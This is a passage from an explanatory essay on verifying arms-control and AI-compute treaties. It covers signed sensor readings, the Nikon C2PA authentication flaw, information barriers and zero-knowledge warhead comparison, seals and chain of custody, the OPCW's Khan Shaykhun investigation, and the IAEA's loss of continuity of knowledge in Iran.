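A signature also provides no information about a reading that never arrives. Message numbers reveal the gap, but not whether the host or a storm cut the cable. For the hall of 10,000 chips, the treaty could count missing readings as training at full speed. A host whose surviving readings add up to 1.9 × 10^25 operations would then be 10^24 operations below the cap. Since the hall can perform 10^19 operations a second, the host could lose all its readings for about 28 hours before going over. This rule would discourage a host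 from cutting the cable, but it would also punish an honest host for a long power failure.

### Valid signatures on falsified photographs

Cameras that sign their pictures have already produced misleading images with valid signatures. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced new software for its Z6III camera that included an "Authenticity Service" to make photographs more credible. The service follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. Each registered camera receives a credential, which is a signed statement that its key belongs to a genuine camera. (Nikon calls these credentials certificates, but they have nothing to do with the certificates that a prover produces.)

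Within about ten days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to misuse the service. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he used the camera's multiple-exposure function, which merges several shots into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that this combined a signed and an unsigned photograph into a single authenticated image. The camera itself signed the image, so Horshack did not need to break the signature scheme or steal the key.

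Nikon suspended the service and later decided to revoke every credential it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation helps only if the software that checks a picture also looks up whether its credential is still valid. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking websites still accepted the falsified images. *Photo news* and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) both report that Nikon could not solve the problem by itself.

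Revocation also affects honest photographers, because their genuine pictures carry the same credentials as the false ones. A treaty monitor would be in a worse position after false signed readings than after a bug in its checker. It could rerun a corrected checker after a bug, but a false reading signed with the right key will pass every later signature check, just as a true one does. The monitor must either keep all the readings signed with that key, including any false ones, or discard them all and lose part of its record.

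Copies with reliable dates would limit the damage. If the monitor stores each reading when it arrives and later learns when a device became faulty, it can still use the readings from before that date. This would not have helped with the Z6III, because the fault was in the same software release that introduced the service.

### Keys taken out of chips

Horshack's images came from a camera that still held its own key. A host could do more with a copy of a key, and some chips meant to protect their keys have failed to do so. Many such chips use their keys for *attestation*, which means signing a statement about their hardware and the software running on it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that physical attacks on these chips have been documented. Someone checking a valid signature cannot tell whether it was made with an authorised key or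 one that an attacker took out of the hardware.

The standard in that article lets an AI developer release a model only to approved machines. A program checks the machine's credentials and signature, whether the credentials have been revoked, and whether the machine's response is fresh before it sends the decryption key. An attacker with a copied attestation key could pass all these checks until someone discovered the theft and revoked the credentials. Agreements on AI that rely on attestation in data centres would face the same problem.

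The problem is more serious when the host owns the building. A company that rents computers in someone else's data centre often worries about outsiders, who would have to get past the guards, but under a treaty the host employs the guards. It can practise on identical chips it has bought, work on the real one between inspections and take as long as it needs. Once it has the key, it can block the sensor's real readings and sign invented ones on another computer, with the right dates and message numbers, so that the monitor receives an unbroken series of valid signatures.

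Simmons's design called for the key to destroy itself if anyone tampered with the package. His linked units add some protection, because the host would need to extract the monitor's and the arbiter's keys in addition to using its own. But all the units sit in the host's borehole, whereas each side can run its checker in its own building. If the units contain the same kind of chip, a method for extracting the key from one may also work on the others. The monitor and the arbiter should therefore choose different chips as well as different algorithms.

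The monitor can also compare the signed record with evidence from outside the host's control. Crawford and Chadwick note that their network combined several kinds of measurement, so evidence from other sources would still count if someone compromised the signatures at one site. Seismometers in many countries will record a large earthquake, and its absence from the borehole's signed record would expose a crude forgery. But a careful host would copy the earthquake into its invented data and leave out only its own small explosion, which distant stations might miss.

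## How can two rivals trust the same sensor?

Distant seismometers may record an explosion, but no instrument outside the host's territory can show whether a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. The sensor has to be next to the container, inside the host's building, and both sides have to trust its readings. Engineers at weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, which makes warhead measurement the most studied case of a sensor that rivals must share.

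They have had little chance to try their ideas in practice. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, identify only one radiation detector ever used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Inspectors used this simple neutron counter under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It could confirm only that an object was not a nuclear weapon, by showing that the neutron count stayed below an agreed threshold. No treaty has yet allowed a measurement to confirm that an object is a warhead, because treaties have limited missiles and bombers instead. A treaty on the warheads themselves would need such a measurement, because a state that promised to dismantle 100 warheads could otherwise hand over 100 dummies and keep the real ones.

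### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector can recognise a warhead by this radiation, but its recording also reveals what the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. Engineers therefore proposed the *information barrier*, a set of hardware, software and procedures around the detector. Electronics behind the barrier analyse the recording, and the inspectors see only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

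The electronics can judge the recording in two ways. An *attribute* test checks for agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* test compares the recording with a reference record from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that with an attribute test, the host knows exactly which ways of cheating will pass. If the threshold were 500 grams, the host could remove all the plutonium above that amount and still get a green light. A template test could catch this, but the barrier would have to store the reference record, which is also secret.

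MacArthur and colleagues observe that a good barrier also hides from the monitor anything that could confirm the host's declaration. From the outside, a device that really measures plutonium looks the same as a box wired to always show green. A certificate does not solve this. In the hall of chips, the monitor could check the ledger line by line because it had the readings, but here the readings are secret. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the green light follows from hidden, signed readings, but those readings would still come from a device the monitor cannot watch at work.

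### The last private inspection

Host certification and equipment authentication are each fairly easy alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private. Suppose the monitor builds the device and brings it to the host's site. The host's engineers take it away to search for hidden transmitters. When they return it, the monitor has to consider that they may have added a hidden switch that turns the light green. If the monitor then takes the device away to look for the switch, the host has to search for transmitters again.

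Buying the device from a shop does not help. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats even a commercial product as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it.

The monitor and the host disagree again after the measurement, when the monitor wants to take the device apart and the host fears that the device's memory still holds secrets. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that thirty years of research had not produced a device that a host would allow near its secret items and whose result an inspector would firmly believe.

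In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that lets each side make a last private inspection of different copies of the device. The two sides first design the device together, so that neither can include a part the other does not understand. The host then certifies several finished copies in private. The monitor picks one copy at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home and pull apart. Any remaining copies go into storage as spares, under seals from both sides. The two sides then test the copy picked for the measurement together and use it.

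The monitor never gets to examine the chosen copy in private, but the host had to prepare all the copies without knowing which ones the monitor would open. An American working group had already recommended random selection for this reason. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Authentication Procedures* that anyone who tampers with a part must do so knowing that the monitor will examine one of these parts in its own facility.

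### One rigged copy in ten

Suppose the host certifies ten copies, of which the monitor uses one and takes three apart. Suppose also that the monitor's engineers recognise a rigged copy whenever they open one. If the host has rigged k copies, its cheat succeeds when the monitor uses a rigged copy and opens only clean ones. The probability is

P(k) = k/10 × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to pick three copies from n. With two rigged copies, the monitor uses one of them 2 times in 10. Nine copies then remain, eight of them clean. There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine, and 56 of these include only clean copies, so the cheat succeeds with probability 0.2 × 56/84, or about 13 per cent.

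| Rigged copies | Monitor uses a rigged copy and opens none | Monitor opens at least one rigged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 92% |

In the remaining cases, the monitor uses a clean copy and notices nothing. A host has the best chance of success if it rigs two copies, but the monitor will then catch it four times as often as the cheat succeeds.

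If the host rigs two copies, opening five copies instead of three cuts its chance of success from 13 to about 9 per cent. Opening more copies does not reduce that chance if the host rigs only one. The monitor uses the rigged copy one time in ten, and when it does, all the copies left to open are clean. Even if the monitor opened all nine, the host would still have a 10 per cent chance of success, though the monitor would catch it the other 90 per cent of the time.

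To get the risk below one in ten, the monitor must either choose from more copies or open the used copy afterwards, which the host wants to prevent. A single rigged copy among 50 would have a 2 per cent chance of being the one used, but MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection becomes cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes.

The host should also have to set out its items, under seal, before the monitor picks a device. If one of the ten copies is rigged, a dummy will then be tested on an unrigged one nine times out of ten. If the monitor picks first, a host whose rigged copy wasn't chosen can present a genuine warhead that day and try again at the next inspection.

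All of these figures depend on the engineers recognising a rigged copy when they open it. If they had only a 1 in 5 chance each time, the host could rig all ten copies. The monitor would then certainly use a rigged one, and the chance that three independent examinations would all miss the tampering is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If all the copies hide the same trick, engineers who miss it once will probably miss it every time, and that chance could be as high as 80 per cent. A flaw in the joint design would also be in every copy.

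Joint testing adds less trust than one might hope. Testers usually have a detector measure a radioactive source that its designers don't know in advance. For a warhead detector, the source would be several kilograms of the host's own plutonium or uranium, and MacArthur and colleagues see no easy way to put it in the device without the host knowing which source it is. A generator that imitates the detector's pulses could test the electronics, but not the detector itself.

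Their procedure also assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement. Joint design needs this assumption because either party can veto a design, so a host that only wanted to delay could keep rejecting designs. The calculation above does not depend on it, since it allows for a host that cheats.

### From agreed requirements to a built device

The engineers who open a copy need something to compare it with. In Brotz's method, the parties first agree on requirements that list every function the device may have and forbid all others. At each stage of development, inspectors then check that the result does everything agreed and nothing more. A result that passes becomes the trusted reference for the next stage. For a circuit board, the stages are drawing a schematic, turning it into a list of connections (a netlist), and laying out the components and wiring.

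Some of these comparisons can be exact. If the parties already trust one copy of a program, they can compare the device's program with that copy bit by bit, and any difference counts as a failure. Often, though, no trusted copy exists yet, or the same program can legitimately take different forms, as when two compilers turn the same source code into different machine code. The inspectors then have to work out what the new version does and compare its functions with the reference. Brotz says these functional comparisons are likely to leave some room for doubt, and many of the tools they need are still research projects or don't exist.

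If someone hides a function in the netlist and the comparison with the schematic misses it, the netlist still becomes the trusted reference. Inspectors who then find the function in the board's layout will assume it was agreed, and later exact comparisons will only show that every new device contains it. Inspectors can guard against this by going back to the original requirements, but Brotz warns that comparing a finished device directly with its requirements may be harder and less certain than inspecting each stage.

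He suggests testing the comparison methods themselves. One organisation would plant changes in some designs and leave others alone, and another would search for the changes without knowing where they were. This would give a detection rate for the kinds of change the testers thought of, but a hostile state would look for a kind they had not thought of.

Certificates could strengthen some of these comparisons. Whether two descriptions of a digital circuit specify the same behavior is a mathematical question, so an AI could search for a proof and a small checker could confirm it. Brotz recommends studying the verification tools that chip makers use to prevent errors. But the final comparison is between a layout file and a physical board, which somebody has to X-ray, so the monitor has to trust the X-ray machine.

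### Sharing out the parts

Another approach is for each party to supply part of the device. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, proposed modules that one party provides and the other can still trust. Polack and colleagues suggest that the two parties supply alternating modules in a chain, so that each controls what goes into and comes out of the other's modules. Data would flow only one way, so a later module could not operate a hidden switch in an earlier one.

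Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, split the most sensitive part between the two sides. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the monitor supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for receiving the result. The host can be sure that the hardware contains no transmitter, and the monitor knows what the program is supposed to compute. But the monitor still needs evidence that the host's hardware runs the program as written, since a rigged processor could do something else.

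In June 2022, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership (Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) tried out equipment from the monitor's side at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, under an imaginary disarmament agreement. A partner other than the United States provided the plant with a wired device, designed at Sandia, for monitoring the custody of an item. The partners wanted to find out how the plant's certification procedures would affect the inspectors' trust in the hardware, software and data.

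In an arrangement like this, the plant's safety and security staff may examine the device out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors must then decide whether to still trust its data. A valid signature would not settle this, since someone could have altered the sensor itself. All four countries are on good terms, so such an exercise can show where the two sides' procedures conflict, but not how well the procedures would work against a host that wanted to cheat.

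### Electronics simple enough to inspect

Much of the difficulty comes from modern chips, which have so many tiny transistors that nobody can check them all. Kouzes and colleagues suggested in 2001 that designers might prefer an older processor for its simplicity. Kütt and Glaser went much further and built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built replicas of it.

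Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a machine. It has so little computing power that hiding extra functions in its software would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s built in a back door that would defeat inspection devices nobody had yet designed, and that the back door has stayed hidden since.

Their device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with those in the template:

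χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band, a measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to the sum and a measurement of 10,300 adds 9. The item passes if the sum stays below a limit the parties have negotiated. The Apple could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes, so a template test does not need a modern processor.

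But Kütt and Glaser's two reasons apply only to the old hardware. They had to add two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers, and a host could hide a switch in either. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so the monitor also has to confirm that the chip in the device is an old one. The secret template must be stored safely too, and *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes storing it on punched cards.

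Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have since built a barrier with no digital components. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* describes a circuit of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each about a centimetre across. A generator fires pulses of neutrons through the item. Fast neutrons arrive first, so the arrival time gives the energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at its own energies. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage shows the time since the pulse. The circuit lets the detector's signals through only while the voltage is between two agreed settings, and a row of lights shows the count. A uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam stops inspectors from working out the item's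 composition from the counts.

In tests that used highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake, the device told the two apart. The secret raw signals can appear in only 15 of its parts, so the host knows where to look for leaks. Either side can X-ray the parts or test samples to destruction.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that information barriers shift the challenge from the warhead to the barrier. They also accept that someone could slip in a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They have not dealt with how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the cables, all of which come before the circuit they made easy to inspect.

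### Comparing warheads without recording them

All these devices record or process secret signals and then hide them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement whose result the monitor could see in full without learning anything secret. In their 2012 paper, Alice has two small bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove it to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob cannot tell what it was because he never learned how many marbles those buckets already held.

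*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which the three researchers published two years later, replaces the marbles with neutrons. A neutron beam passes through the item and reaches an array of detectors filled with a gel-like material, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead will produce at each position, and secretly preloads each detector with the number needed to reach a fixed total. This total is the count that the beam would produce with no object in the way, according to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

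Suppose the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 1,800 bubbles at one position. The host preloads that detector with 3,200. After the measurement, the count will be about 5,000, with a typical random variation of about 70 (the square root of 5,000). The other detectors will show about the same count, so the counts contain no information about the warhead. If a dummy lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the detector will show about 5,500, far outside the normal variation.

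The preload has to vary randomly too. If the host always put in exactly 3,200 bubbles, only the 1,800 from the beam would vary, typically by about 42. After enough measurements, the monitor could infer the secret number from the variation.

A dishonest host could instead preload the detectors to match a dummy, so the monitor decides at the last moment which detector array goes with which item. One item is a standard that both sides accept as genuine, and the other is the item under test. If the two differ, the host can prepare an array for each, but the monitor has a 1 in 2 chance of swapping them and exposing the fraud. After five rounds with fresh arrays, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32 (about 3 per cent). As with the random choice of copies, the host must commit to its arrays before the monitor chooses.

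The 2014 paper claims that simulated tests could detect missing material with high reliability "while revealing zero information". In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) present scenarios that include removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, from one ring of a test object. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) later showed in the laboratory that such detectors can confirm two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*).

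### Did a measurement take place?

In September 2014, a panel at Sandia examined the protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) thought the monitor's last-minute choice was one of the protocol's most valuable features, because it gives the monitor some confidence even if the monitor cannot see the measurement. But they doubted the comparison with cryptography. The verifier in a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof cannot pass on its certainty, since it could have made up the record itself, whereas both sides in arms control usually want to convince other states.

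In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, presented at a meeting in Beijing in December 2015, Marleau also asks how the inspector knows that a relevant measurement took place and whether both sides had confirmed the standard item beforehand.

His concern about the measurement is serious, because the host could preload every detector with 5,000 bubbles and never turn on the beam. Each picture would then be perfectly flat, and every item would pass. The monitor could test for this by bringing an object of its own that ought to fail, but the test would reveal the secret that the protocol is meant to protect. Suppose the monitor's object lets through enough neutrons for 4,000 bubbles at the position in the example. The detector then shows 7,200, so the monitor can subtract 4,000 to get the preload of 3,200, and subtract that from 5,000 to get the warhead's secret count of 1,800.

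An accident could do the same. If the beam fails, the detectors show only the preload, and even a small misalignment between the item and the detectors can leave the item's outlines in the picture. The panel suggested mixing all the detectors together before counting, so that nobody could tell which position each count came from, but it was unsure whether the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

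Glaser and Goldston propose that the host check the result in private first. To prevent the host from changing anything, someone would photograph the detectors before this check and leave the film undeveloped. Once the host released the detectors, the monitor could compare them with the photographs. The panel warned that letting the host withhold results would weaken the benefit of the monitor's choice. A treaty would at least have to limit how often the host could withhold results, because otherwise it could withhold every result that exposed a dummy.

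Marleau later helped develop a design that needs no secret preload. In his *Final Summary Report* on the COGNIZANT project (2025), he argues that the Princeton and MIT protocols still have an information barrier, made of physical parts. Inspectors must not see Princeton's preloaded detectors or MIT's foils, which makes the equipment harder to authenticate.

His design puts one detector between two items, inside a rotating mask. Wherever one side of the mask blocks radiation, the opposite side lets it through. If the items are identical, the detector might receive 70 counts from item A and 30 from item B at one moment, then 30 from A and 70 from B half a turn later. The total stays at 100 as the mask turns, apart from random variation. If the items differ, the total rises and falls. The host puts no secret information into the device, so the monitor may be able to open it and inspect the detector,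 the motor and the mask. The monitor can also test it with a trusted radioactive source, placed at a distance the monitor chooses.

In August 2025, Marleau's team tried the neutron version and a gamma-ray version at the Pantex Plant in Texas. They measured two assemblies built like nuclear weapons, but without the explosives and electrical components, and confirmed both matches and differences. Inspectors could still learn design details from small fluctuations if they saved the counts from many measurements, so under the proposed procedure they see only whether each count stayed within agreed limits.

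A match still shows only that two items are alike, so two empty containers would also match. At least one comparison must therefore include a warhead that the monitor already trusts, although Marleau notes that this comparison can come later. The monitor could match items A and B this year and compare B with a trusted warhead next year, as long as it can be sure nobody has replaced B in the meantime.

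## How do they know where the data and the measured object came from?

Item B may spend a year in storage between the two comparisons. If the host swaps it for a dummy in that time, the second comparison will be accurate and validly signed, but it will be of a different object. The hall of chips had the same weakness, since a host could move accurate sensors from busy racks to idle ones. A sensor measures what is in front of it now, but the monitor also needs to know the object's history.

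Inspectors establish where the data and the measured object came from with a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who held an object, device or sample and what they did to it.

### Following one warhead

Suppose item B is a warhead in a closed container. It leaves a missile base by lorry, spends a year in storage, and then goes to a plant where the host will take it apart.

The monitor needs a way to recognise the container. Anyone can copy a painted serial number, so a better tag is one that even its maker could not reproduce, such as a drop of clear plastic full of tiny reflective flakes. At the base, the monitor photographs the flakes, then compares the pattern later. A match proves that this is the same tag. The monitor must still trust that nobody has moved the tag to another container, and that the container held a warhead when the tag was attached.

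Next, the monitor closes the lid with a seal. The seal only has to show afterwards whether someone opened the lid, so it doesn't need to be strong. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, uses the broader term "tamper-indicating devices" and pairs them with tamper-indicating enclosures. The container needs both, since a host could leave the seal alone, cut through the back and weld the hole shut. If the seal and walls are intact, nobody has been inside, provided the host can't copy the seal or reopen it without leaving a trace.

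The host's drivers transport the container, and a tracker proves only where the tracker itself went. But if an inspector finds the right tag and an intact seal on arrival, the monitor needs to trust the inspector who attached the seal and the one who read it, rather than the drivers.

*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) discusses equipment planned for Mayak, a Russian facility for storing plutonium from weapons. One device would check every canister on arrival for weapon-grade plutonium. Another would measure a sample of the stored canisters during inspections. Between inspections, cameras, seals and radiation sensors would cover all the canisters. Russia was to build the equipment, so the Americans also had to satisfy themselves that it contained no hidden switch. A camera can prove that nothing crossed its field of view while it was recording,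 but the monitor must still trust that there is no other way out and that the recording has no missing minutes.

At the plant, an inspector checks the tag and seal and watches the host open the container. The host then takes the warhead into a room to dismantle it, and the inspector may not enter during this work because the parts are secret. The parts come out in separate boxes, perhaps plutonium in one and explosives in another, and each box needs its own tag and seal. The inspector can search the room beforehand for hidden dummies and afterwards for anything left behind, but has to trust that the search was thorough.

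All these steps go into a log. The host's AI could certify, across 10,000 entries, that every container that left one site reached the next with the same tag, that no seal was in two places at once, and that no journey took longer than the treaty allows. Signatures would show that nobody had changed the entries after they were signed. But an inspector who mistakes a copied seal for the original will sign a false entry with a valid key, and the checker will accept it.

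### How much is an intact seal worth?

Suppose that before looking at the seal, the monitor puts the chance that the host has swapped a given item at t. If the seal exposes a fraction d of all attempts to open it, the chance of a swap after the monitor finds the seal intact is

t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + (1 − t)]

If t is 10 per cent, a seal that exposes nine attempts in ten lowers the chance of a swap to about 1 per cent, and one that exposes half of them lowers it to about 5 per cent. If the host's specialists can always reopen the seal unnoticed, the inspector's visit leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

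The value of d has to come from tests in which specialists try to open sealed boxes without leaving a trace. Tolk wants all parties to an agreement to do these vulnerability assessments. But a host whose engineers find a way through a seal has a good reason to report that they failed. The monitor should therefore rely on its own tests and treat their result as optimistic, because the host may know a method that the monitor's testers did not think of.

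Seals also break by accident. If rust and rough handling break 1 in 100 seals each year, a store with 1,000 canisters will have about ten broken seals at every annual inspection, even if the host is honest. The monitor can measure those canisters again. According to Geelhood and colleagues, how often the monitor must repeat its measurements depends on how far it can trust the store's cameras and seals.

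If a fire destroys the whole monitoring system, all 1,000 canisters are in doubt. Suppose the host used the confusion to swap ten of them for dummies. Measuring 50 canisters at random would give the monitor a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to measure about 260. With this extra work, new measurements can replace a broken chain of custody if the objects are still there and the monitor knows what a genuine one looks like.

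### The first genuine warhead

With plutonium canisters, the monitor can check for agreed properties. A template test is harder to set up because it needs a reference record from a genuine warhead, and the zero-knowledge warhead protocol also needs a genuine standard. No template test can show that the first warhead was genuine, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the host supplies a dummy as the standard, every matching dummy will pass and every real warhead will fail.

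Engineers face a milder version of this problem with the measuring equipment because, unlike a warhead, it can be bought anonymously. Tolk recommends buying hardware this way so that an adversary can't alter it first, and describes checking parts against a "golden copy" bought through a trusted channel.

The monitor therefore needs some reason other than the measurement to accept the first warhead as genuine. The usual suggestion is to take it from a ready-to-use missile that the monitor chooses at short notice. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack would weaken its defence by putting dummies on them, and it would not know in advance which missile the monitor would pick.

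A larger sample makes this argument much stronger. Suppose the host has 100 missiles with one warhead each and has put identical dummies on 20 of them. If the monitor picks one missile, the reference record has a 20 per cent chance of coming from a dummy. If it picks five and compares their warheads with each other, the chance that all five are dummies is about 1 in 4,900. In about 68 per cent of cases the five will include both kinds, and the mismatch will expose the host. In the remaining 32 per cent, all five will be genuine.

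This works only if the host can't change what is on its missiles between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. It also requires all five warheads to be of the same type, and it doesn't work for types that the host keeps only in storage. Plutonium changes as it ages, so the parties would have to agree on how far an old record may differ from a new measurement.

The reference record also needs a chain of custody. The warhead has to get from the missile to the measuring device without being swapped, and the record then has to be kept intact for as long as the treaty lasts. The host won't let the monitor take the record home, because it is secret, and the monitor won't leave it in the host's sole care. They would have to lock it up under seals from both sides, so its security would again depend on how good the seals are. Reference recordings of chip activity would need similar protection.

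### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

In the cases so far, the host and monitor have agreed in advance how to keep custody. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, often has to start its investigation of an attack with objects that other people have already handled.

On 4 April 2017, the press and social media reported a chemical attack in the area of Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the Syrian province of Idlib. The OPCW (2017) sent an advance team to a neighbouring country within 24 hours of hearing of the attack, but the team never reached the town. Al-Bab (2017), a blog on Middle Eastern affairs, quotes the reasons in the OPCW's report, including the security situation and the lack of permission when the team first set out.

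The evidence fell into three groups, each with a chain of custody that began at a different point:

| Evidence | Where the OPCW's own custody began | What the OPCW had to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from casualties and bodies | When the team collected them or watched someone take them | Where and how the person was exposed |
| Environmental samples | When someone handed them over | Where they came from and who had handled them |
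| Munition fragments at the scene | Nowhere, since the team could not examine them there | What they were and how they got there |

*UN: Sarin gas found in Khan Sheikhoun probe samples* (The New Arab) reports that OPCW investigators watched as samples were taken from three victims, and that the OPCW also analysed samples from dead animals found near the point of impact. The tests found traces of the nerve agent sarin. The investigators considered these results alongside autopsy and hospital records, witness testimony, photographs and video, and concluded that "a significant number of people were exposed to sarin" and that some of them had died of it.

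Russia, the Syrian government's ally, rejected the investigation. Truthdig's *Syria’s Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an opinion piece also critical of the OPCW, summarises Russia's objections. The investigators had not inspected the town or Shayrat, the air base the sarin had supposedly come from. They had relied on samples from victims who had fled to Turkey, where Russia thought collusion was possible. Both team leaders were British, and Britain was among the governments that blamed Syria.

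The first objection is correct, and the OPCW never claimed to have visited the town. It only slightly weakens the finding that people were exposed, because the OPCW had custody of some samples from the moment they were taken from the victims. To fake those, someone would have had to expose the victims to sarin elsewhere or tamper with the samples despite the team's presence. The objection is much stronger against conclusions about how the sarin arrived, which depend on the crater, the fragments and the samples from the ground, because a laboratory can detect sarin in a soil sample but can't establish where the soil was collected.

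The complaint about the team leaders concerns people, so testing samples could not settle it. A practical precaution is to divide each sample in front of witnesses and keep half under seal for another laboratory. Russia could then have repeated the chemical analysis with chemists it trusted, but the sealed half would have had the same uncertain origin as the first.

The main dispute soon shifted from the chemistry to who had released the sarin. Al-Bab's headline in July 2017 was that Syria agreed sarin had been used. The OPCW's fact-finding team had no mandate to determine who had released it. A separate inquiry, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017), was set up to identify those responsible. It held the Syrian government responsible, and Syria and Russia rejected that finding.

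Russia has itself offered evidence with a similar gap. In another investigation, of an attack at Um Hosh near Aleppo, Russia gave the OPCW a mortar shell with traces of sulfur mustard, according to The New Arab. The team did not visit that site either, so anyone checking where the shell had been before the handover had to rely on Russia's account.

### Iran's centrifuges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. It can't measure every item every day, so once its inspectors have verified an item, they use seals, cameras and regular visits to make sure the result still holds. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*. In Iran it lost continuity twice, first for the machines that enrich uranium and then for the uranium itself.

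Under a 2015 nuclear agreement, the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment Iran used to make rotor tubes and bellows, two key parts of a centrifuge. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began abandoning its own commitments in stages in May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021. For the next fifteen months, IAEA surveillance equipment kept recording, but the data stayed in Iran.

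In June 2022, Iran decided to remove the equipment. The IAEA (2022) reported that its inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan on 9 June, and stored them there with their data, under IAEA seals. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that even if Iran returned fully to the agreement, inspectors could no longer be sure that it had declared every centrifuge made since February 2021.

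Better computation could not have closed this gap, even though an AI could watch fifteen months of footage quickly. According to a later IAEA report (2022), the agency would first have to determine whether the footage was complete and accurate. Even if it was, and Iran handed over all its records, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges.

A state's current stock equals its stock at the last count, plus what it has made since, minus what it has broken or used up. Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 rotors before a gap of three years, and the workshops could have made up to 2,000 more in that time. If the state then presents 2,200 and declares that it made 1,200, all 2,200 will pass inspection, but measuring them can't rule out that the state has up to 800 more elsewhere.

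By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it would not "be possible to restore" continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, IAEA, 2025).

### Iran's uranium

For uranium, the record remained good until June 2025. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA stopped its inspections on 13 June, when Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites. The United States later joined the attacks, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

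The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The IAEA inferred the other 8 kg from Iran's reports and from how the plants had previously run. It could calculate this amount because the unverified period was short and the plants were familiar.

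After that date, the same method no longer worked. On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where highly enriched uranium had been stored. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. By June 2026, the IAEA could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

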